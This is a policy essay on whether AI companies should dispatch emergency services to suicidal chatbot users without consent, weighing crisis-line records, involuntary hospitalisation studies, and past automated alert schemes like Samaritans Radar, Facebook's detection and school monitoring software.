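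### A user who named nobody

A 58-year-old lorry driver, divorced and living alone, tells ChatGPT that he has been saving up his sleeping pills. He has never opened the settings, so he hasn't named a trusted contact. The company can infer almost nothing about his wishes from this, because he has probably never heard of the feature. He has neither refused help nor agreed to let the company tell anyone.

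If a man is saving pills, the company could try to find a relative. If he uses an agent that can read his email, it might find his ex-wife's address within seconds. But the agent shouldn't write to her without asking him, because she may be unkind, they may no longer speak, or she may be the reason he is saving the pills.

The chatbot can ask him now, as it might have months ago, "Is there anyone you'd want to know about this?" If he names his daughter, it can help him write to her, or send the message itself if he agrees and it has the means. Because he consents at the time, he doesn't need to have chosen a contact in the settings. If he says that she would be better off without him, the chatbot should treat this as a symptom of the crisis and gently question it, because it is the belief that Lockman describes. He might also accept a call from a crisis service, if one in his area can call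 him, since some people who would never call such a service will answer when it calls them.

Suppose he refuses all of this but says that he won't take the pills tonight. The company should respect his refusal, and the chatbot should keep talking to him, ask him to put the pills out of reach, and raise the subject again the next time he writes. He is in danger, but he is an adult who may well have the capacity to make this decision, and a report to the police would take away the one place where he has spoken honestly.

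If he writes that he has just swallowed them, the chatbot should tell him to call an ambulance immediately, and offer to place the call if it can. If he stops replying and the company knows where he is, it has good reason to call one without his agreement, because it is no longer predicting what he might do, and within an hour he may be unable to change his mind. OpenAI's August 2025 rule was about the police, and he needs a paramedic. But in many places the company can't choose who responds, and how much the call helps depends partly on who does.

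## What happens after help is sent unasked

Sending an ambulance to the lorry driver would be an unrequested dispatch, meaning that police or an ambulance are sent to someone who has not agreed to it. AI companies have published almost nothing about how users fare afterwards. The best evidence comes from crisis lines, psychiatric hospitals and earlier alert schemes.

### How often a crisis line sends help

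The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 American crisis centres. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Drapeau (2024) compiled its records for Vibrant, which runs the network. The largest set covers 1,968,317 calls between the 2020 and 2023 financial years. Counsellors sent emergency services in 2.0% of these calls and judged 66,209 callers to be at imminent risk of suicide.

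| What happened | Calls | Compared with all imminent-risk calls |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor sent help and the caller agreed | 16,779 | 25.3% |
| Counsellor sent help without agreement | 16,402 | 24.8% |
| Responders couldn't find the caller | 5,578 | 8.4% |

Counsellors sent help without agreement in about one call in 120. The percentages in the last column are rough because centres counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, and some dispatches may have gone to callers not classed as at imminent risk. The number of centres sending in data also fell from 92 to 20 over the four years. The records don't show whether the people who were sent help survived, went to hospital or called again.

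In 2007, the share of calls in which a centre sent emergency services ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across four centres. Differences in their callers and in the local alternatives to the police may explain part of the gap, but some of it probably comes from the phrase "imminent risk". The lifeline's definition requires a desire and intent to die, the capability to act, and a "close temporal connection" between the person's present state and a possible suicide. Drapeau accepts that "close" needs a clearer meaning and that two counsellors may judge the same caller differently. The psychiatrist Robert Simon wrote that talk of imminence "casts a spell of certitude where none exists". AI companies also use the word "imminent" in their reporting rules, and their reviewers have even less information than counsellors do.

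A company that reports a user resembles a relative who rings the lifeline about somebody else. In 2021 data from 163 centres, these third-party calls were the only type in which emergency services were sent more often without agreement than with it (28% of imminent-risk calls compared with 16%), presumably because the counsellor often can't ask the person at risk. An earlier study of third-party calls found that counsellors were more likely to involve emergency services when they couldn't tell whether an attempt was under way. Companies will often be in the same position, so if they start reporting suicidal users, many of the visits will probably be unwelcome.

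Crisis lines have also done too little. Researchers who listened in on calls to American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Emergency services went out in only six. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did nothing to start a rescue. In response, the lifeline wrote its guidelines on imminent risk. By 2012, in a study of eight centres, help went to 77% of callers who had already begun an attempt, and in another 10% the counsellor reduced the danger enough by talking.

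### Sending help as a last resort

The 988 Lifeline requires counsellors to try every less intrusive option first. They may send help without the person's agreement only if an attempt is under way, or if the person is at imminent risk and can't or won't take any step towards safety. The Lifeline's 2024 statement on involving the police gives three reasons for keeping this option. Most suicidal people remain ambivalent until the end, and someone who rings a suicide prevention line probably wants, at least partly, to live. Extreme distress narrows people's thinking, so they can't see other ways to reduce their pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further.

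This is soft paternalism, since each reason casts doubt on whether the refusal is a settled, competent choice. The argument from ambivalence is weaker for a chatbot, because a man who opened ChatGPT to rewrite his CV and mentioned suicide an hour later has not contacted a service whose stated purpose is to keep him alive.

The lifeline acknowledges the "questionable efficacy" of a police response to suicide risk, and since 2024 it has required centres to look for alternatives to calling 911, the American emergency number. Counsellors must learn that police are armed and that people in crisis have died in these encounters. They must also learn that a visit can shame a whole household, discourage someone from seeking help again, or expose a person to an abusive partner, and that an ambulance or hospital bill can worsen money troubles that contributed to the crisis.

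Leigh, Latty and colleagues, in *The Problem with 988*, think these concessions don't go nearly far enough. They wrote the 2024 report for Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by and for transgender people that doesn't send police without the caller's consent, and they want all crisis lines to adopt the same rule. They collected 210 survey responses and interviewed 26 people, some of whom described police violence, forced medication, lost jobs and stronger suicidal thoughts after a crisis line sent responders. These accounts show that serious harm happens but not how often, because people who had been through a bad intervention had more reason to take part.

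Their complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The lifeline advertises itself as confidential, but they say its advertising doesn't mention that a call can bring the police. The research team asked the responsible federal agency for data on emergency interventions in 2022 and again in 2023. The agency sent a partial reply in July 2024 that contained no such data. Leigh and colleagues also doubt the lifeline's figure of under 2%, citing a survey in which 21 states reported that an average of 3.6% of calls led to a police dispatch. That survey included other crisis lines, so it doesn't contradict the lifeline's figure, but better records would settle the question.

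A warning at the start of each call would take little effort, and callers could then decide what to say. A complete ban on sending help without consent is much harder to accept, because it would apply even to a caller who has taken an overdose, is losing consciousness and refuses help. The ten calls in 2003 and 2004 give some idea of how such a ban would work in practice.

### The death of Alexander Taylor

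In April 2025 police in Port St. Lucie, Florida, shot and killed Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. According to *The New York Times*, Taylor had come to believe that a conscious being called Juliet lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. When his father, Kent Taylor, dismissed the conversations, Alexander punched him, and Kent called the police. Alexander then picked up a butcher's knife and said he would make the officers shoot him. Kent called again to say that his son was mentally ill and to ask the police to use non-lethal weapons.

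While he waited outside, Alexander typed "I'm dying today" to ChatGPT, which replied sympathetically and offered crisis resources. When the officers arrived, he ran at them with the knife.

Kent, not an AI company, made this call, and he had good reason to, because his son had already hit him. His son died even though Kent had supplied nearly everything a dispatcher could want to know. An AI company calling the police about the same man would have known less than his father did, and might not have known about the diagnosis, the knife or who else was in the house.

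Most police visits end without anybody being hurt, and one death can't show how dangerous they usually are, but the risk is still high enough to matter. *The Washington Post*, which began counting fatal police shootings in 2015, found signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. A mobile crisis team, made up of mental health workers who visit people at home, is usually a better choice for somebody who is suicidal and unarmed. For a man with a knife, the team would probably have asked the police to come too.

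### The Allegheny County study

A police visit often ends at a hospital, where a doctor decides whether to hold the person. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) measures how that decision affects patients in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. A relative, doctor or police officer there can ask for somebody to be evaluated. If an emergency doctor finds that mental illness makes the person a danger to themselves or others, the hospital can hold them for up to five days, or longer with a court's approval.

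The researchers compared patients who arrived at the same hospital during the same kind of shift but happened to see different doctors. The county's emergency departments assign patients almost at random, because whichever doctor becomes free next takes the most urgent case on the list. Some doctors hospitalise far more people than others. Comparing the patients whom doctors kept with those they released would be misleading, because doctors try to keep the sickest.

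Suppose a lenient doctor hospitalises 64% of patients and a strict one 93%, roughly the rates near the two ends of the county's range. If each sees 1,000 similar patients, the strict doctor hospitalises 290 more. If three more of the strict doctor's patients die, the extra deaths must be among the 290 whom the two doctors would treat differently, since everyone else would have had the same treatment from either doctor. Three extra deaths among 290 people raise their death rate by about one percentage point.

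Emanuel and colleagues applied a statistical version of this reasoning, called instrumental variables, to 16,630 first evaluations between 2014 and 2023. They estimated that 43% of the people evaluated would be hospitalised by some doctors but not by others. For these people, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of both harms it is supposed to prevent.

| Within three months of the evaluation | If released | If hospitalised |
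|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Faced a charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Lost work and housing may explain part of this. In the quarter after the evaluation, hospitalisation reduced earnings by $1,128, about 19% of what employed patients had been making. It also made people who hadn't recently used a homeless shelter more likely to need one. The researchers found no clear improvement in whether patients took their medicine or saw an outpatient clinic afterwards. A referral may achieve little anyway, since Columbia Gorge News reports that most of the county's listed outpatient providers for people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, can't be reached.

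The method can't measure the effect of hospitalisation in clear-cut cases. Hospital may well save the life of a man who has just tried to hang himself, but if every doctor would hospitalise him, there are no similar patients released by a lenient doctor to compare him with. The study also excludes people under 18 or over 64, people who had been evaluated before, and people who went into hospital voluntarily.

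The study's results may not apply elsewhere. The county's doctors hospitalised 78% of the people they evaluated, a high rate that the researchers link partly to a 2012 shooting at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital. Where doctors hospitalise fewer people, the borderline patients are probably more ill and may benefit more from a stay.

For an AI company, the study's most important gap is that everyone in it had already been taken to hospital, usually by the police. The comparison therefore measures the effect of keeping people in hospital, not of taking them there. Emanuel and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of taking people there by comparing the officials who approve requests for an evaluation, since they also vary in strictness. They found no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

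### Criticisms and replies

deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, called for a retraction. A writer who credits involuntary treatment with saving his life, deBoer objects that the hospitalised patients were sicker to begin with, since 48% had a serious mental illness, compared with 29% of those released. That would be a fatal flaw in an ordinary comparison. But the study groups patients by which doctor they happened to see, so the difference in illness between hospitalised and released patients doesn't affect the result. Welle, who works for the county, calls this objection "a complete red herring" in Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*.

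It would matter if strict doctors saw sicker patients, and deBoer suspects they do, for instance because a nurse steers difficult cases towards a particular colleague. The researchers compared strict and lenient doctors' patients on age, past diagnoses, earlier emergency visits, the reason for the evaluation and other factors, and found no significant pattern. This check can't cover unrecorded factors, such as how supportive a patient's family was.

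A stronger objection is that doctors affect patients in ways other than hospitalising them. A doctor who rarely hospitalises people may be better at calming them down or finding them a clinic. If so, that doctor's patients would do better partly because of this skill, and hospital would look more harmful than it is. Emanuel and colleagues point out that a separate team treats patients once they are admitted. This answers the objection only for admitted patients, and the researchers acknowledge that no test can fully confirm that doctors affect patients only through the decision to hospitalise.

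The method also assumes that strict and lenient doctors broadly agree on who is most dangerous. deBoer thinks one doctor may worry more about suicidal thoughts and another about aggression. The researchers found that doctors who were strict with one kind of patient tended to be strict with others, and the results barely changed when they measured strictness separately for patients who had attempted suicide.

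deBoer argues that deaths and violent crimes are too rare in a sample of this size. Welle replies that, if so, the results wouldn't have been statistically significant. Statistical significance supports the direction of the effect more than its size, because estimates based on few deaths can easily be too large. A reader commenting on Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' own summary, noted that the effect on violent crime disappears among people the police had referred. The researchers answered that there were too few such cases to be confident that the effect was absent.

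Both sides agree that the study doesn't show that all involuntary hospitalisation is harmful. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"*, the researchers write that this conclusion would be incorrect, though they think hospitals overuse the practice. In *When care is compulsory*, Welle told Public Source that abolishing the county's system would be "a tragic conclusion", and that doctors should hospitalise fewer people in uncertain cases. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab, who first doubted the result, said in the same article that a doctor who is unsure should send the patient home.

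That advice is hard to follow because doctors can expect more trouble over a patient they release than over one they keep. In October 2026 a Pennsylvania court allowed a police officer to sue a hospital that had released a man less than a day into an involuntary stay. The man later shot the officer (O'Brien, 2026, *Shot cop can sue Pa. hospital for releasing future murderer*). A patient who loses a job because of an unnecessary stay is much less likely to make the news. AI companies face the same lopsided pressure when deciding which users to report.

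### When hospital seems to help

Other research suggests that timing matters. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study of American veterans who came to hospital with suicidal thoughts or after an attempt. Psychiatric admission was associated with a lower risk of another attempt over the next year for those who had attempted suicide within the past day. It made no difference on average for those whose attempt was two to seven days old or who had only thought about suicide. The researchers estimated that choosing patients for admission individually could prevent 16% of the attempts while reducing admissions by 13%, according to U.S. Medicine's *No Benefit from Hospital Stay for Some Suicidal Veterans*.

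*Variation between hospitals in inpatient admission practices for self-harm patients* compares hospitals that admit many people after self-harm with hospitals that admit few. Psychiatric admission appeared to raise the share who harmed themselves again within a year by about 12 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than the Allegheny study's, because two hospitals can differ in many more ways than two doctors on the same shift.

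In England, the suicide rate was higher among patients treated at home by crisis teams than among patients in psychiatric hospitals. The researchers concluded that home treatment may not suit some vulnerable people.

These results support treating the lorry driver differently before and after he swallows the pills. Once he has taken them, he needs a hospital, and few doctors would disagree. While he is only saving them up, the decision to send help is much closer to a judgment call. A forced hospital stay could make him lose his job without making him safer, and that possible harm raises the threshold for acting.

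### Samaritans Radar

Automated alerts about suicide are older than chatbots. On 29 October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free Twitter tool meant to give friends a second chance to notice a cry for help. Users signed up to have it monitor the accounts they followed. When someone they followed posted one of a list of phrases suggesting distress, Radar emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

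The people being watched had not agreed to it and were not told. The campaign petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* put the number of monitored accounts at over 900,000 by the second day. Critics pointed out that a stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when their target was "especially down", as quoted in the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. Others mocked the false alarms, which were inevitable because the tool matched phrases without accounting for their meaning.

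Samaritans first answered that the tweets were public and that lives might be at stake. It suspended Radar after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reports that the British data protection regulator later found that the charity had failed to comply with the law.

Samaritans Radar ran for nine days, which was too short to show whether its alerts helped anybody. The design would have failed the proportionality test anyway, because there was an obvious, less intrusive alternative. Samaritans could have let people sign up for Radar to monitor their own tweets and choose who would receive the alerts. OpenAI's Trusted Contact works in much the same way.

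### Facebook

Facebook began using AI in 2017 to find posts and live videos that suggested suicide. Trained staff reviewed what the software flagged and could ask local emergency services to visit the person who posted. In November 2018 the company said it had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. It didn't operate the system in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter.

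The figure of 3,500 counts visits, so it can't show how many of the people visited were in danger or how they were a month later. *The New York Times* described one visit in 2018. Police in Ohio found a woman whom Facebook had reported, and she told them she wasn't thinking of suicide. An officer said she had to go to hospital for an assessment, either voluntarily or in custody. She may have been hiding the truth, as many people in danger do. In a chat, a denial would lead to another question, but it isn't enough to make the police leave once they are at the door.

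In 2019 the researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous argued that Facebook's programme resembled medical research and needed similar oversight, including openness about its results. An AI company could follow this advice fairly easily by asking the emergency services what they found, contacting the user some weeks later if the user agrees, and publishing the totals.

### Software that watches pupils

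Many American schools use software from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Lightspeed to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. The best figures on false alarms come from schools that had to release their records. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged nearly 1,200 incidents in ten months, the Associated Press reported in 2025. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms caused by homework.

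A school can deal with many of these alarms easily, since a teacher who knows the pupil can tell that the flagged text is just an essay. The remaining third may include pupils whom nobody else had noticed. But an alert at night or at the weekend may go to the police instead. *The New York Times* described a 17-year-old girl whose family was visited by officers late at night because the software had found a poem she wrote years earlier. A counsellor would have cleared that up by asking her about it the next morning.

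In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, according to the Associated Press. That is about one hospitalisation for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have been in great danger, but the count doesn't show how many, because it records decisions to hospitalise, not what would have happened otherwise. The Allegheny study doesn't help here either, because it excluded everyone under 18.

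Gaggle publishes estimates of the lives it has saved. To test these estimates, researchers would have to compare similar schools with and without Gaggle's software and count suicide attempts, hospital stays and pupils who stopped writing honestly. A RAND report in 2023 found hardly any research on whether these systems are accurate or prevent suicide.

### Fear of asking for help

In April 2023 the Pew Charitable Trusts and the polling company Ipsos asked 5,052 American adults about using the 988 line. Drapeau reports that 41% were concerned that a call would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail.

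These fears look exaggerated given a rate of about one call in 120, but the chance is far higher for somebody who has a suicide plan and refuses every milder step. That is also the person the lifeline most wants to hear from. Some of the 41% who reported worry in the survey would probably call anyway.

Leigh and colleagues' interviews show that fear of unrequested help can affect a conversation even when nobody sends it. Some participants avoided crisis lines altogether. Others called but weighed each answer, because a wrong one might bring responders to the door. One said the threat of intervention "makes it really hard to be vulnerable". A man who has had suicidal thoughts on and off for years may call to keep tonight's from becoming dangerous, then spend the call trying to show that he isn't in immediate danger. *Fear, Force, and Inequality* (Sears, 2026) reports new research on veterans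 who keep quiet for fear of hospitalisation. The article appeared on Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, but the lifeline now teaches its own counsellors about the same concern.

A rescue policy could deter enough users from confiding to cancel out its benefit without anybody noticing. Suppose that sending police to 100 suicidal users who have refused help saves two lives. If the policy also leads 1,000 others to stop confiding, and confiding would have saved one in 500 of them, two of them die as a result. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for a chatbot. The company's records would include the lives saved but not the lives lost, because the users who died would never have written anything to flag.

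Keeping the policy secret would avoid some deterrence until the first police visit made the news. Publishing how often help is sent without agreement may work better. Many people who expect the police would probably be reassured to learn that counsellors do this in fewer than 1% of calls, and only after trying everything else. An AI company could publish its own rate too.

### What rescue and follow-up can achieve

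The evidence against unrequested dispatch does not justify leaving people alone. Most people who survive a suicidal crisis do not go on to kill themselves. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Some might have climbed down without help, so the figure doesn't show how many lives the rescuers saved. But it is strong evidence against the belief that a suicidal person who is stopped will simply find another way.

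The weeks after a rescue are dangerous. Van Gelderen and colleagues report that in the first three months after people leave a psychiatric hospital, their suicide rate is about 100 times the global average. Much of this is because they were already very ill. Still, in one English study of patients who killed themselves after leaving hospital, about half died before their first follow-up appointment.

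Even simple contact during this period can help. In a World Health Organization trial in five countries, 1,867 people who had attempted suicide received either usual care or a one-hour talk followed by nine short calls or visits over 18 months. By the end, 0.2% of those who had the extra contact had died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of the others. Usual care in those hospitals offered very little, so the benefit might be smaller where services are better.

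The psychiatrist Jerome Motto reduced suicides by sending former patients short, friendly letters. But when researchers later sent American service members and veterans 13 personal emails over two years, they found no significant difference in suicide attempts. In another trial, text messages seemed to help teenagers who had left hospital resist suicidal urges, while extra phone calls had no effect on their suicide attempts. Van Gelderen and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which features make such contact work. An AI company therefore can't assume that automated messages would reduce suicides as Motto's letters did.

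A careful conversation at the hospital may also help. *Psychosocial Assessment of Self-Harm Patients and Risk of Repeat Presentation* links a full assessment of patients' needs and circumstances to an 18% lower risk of their returning to the hospital after harming themselves again, though the researchers warn that the estimate may be unreliable.

Nearly all of this contact came from people, and many of the patients had agreed to it. That favours funding follow-up before more dispatches. Allegheny County is moving in this direction, with plans for an overnight refuge staffed by people who have recovered from mental illness and for teams of mental health workers who answer some emergency calls instead of the police. It is also introducing court-ordered outpatient treatment, which two researchers interviewed by Public Source consider the wrong lesson to draw from a study about the harms of compulsion.

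If a company calls an ambulance for the lorry driver, it shouldn't treat the case as closed when the paramedics arrive. He may come home to an empty flat three days later, having missed a shift and with a hospital bill to pay. If he opens the chat again, the assistant should tell him plainly who made the call and why, ask how he has been since, and help him arrange for somebody to ring him that week.
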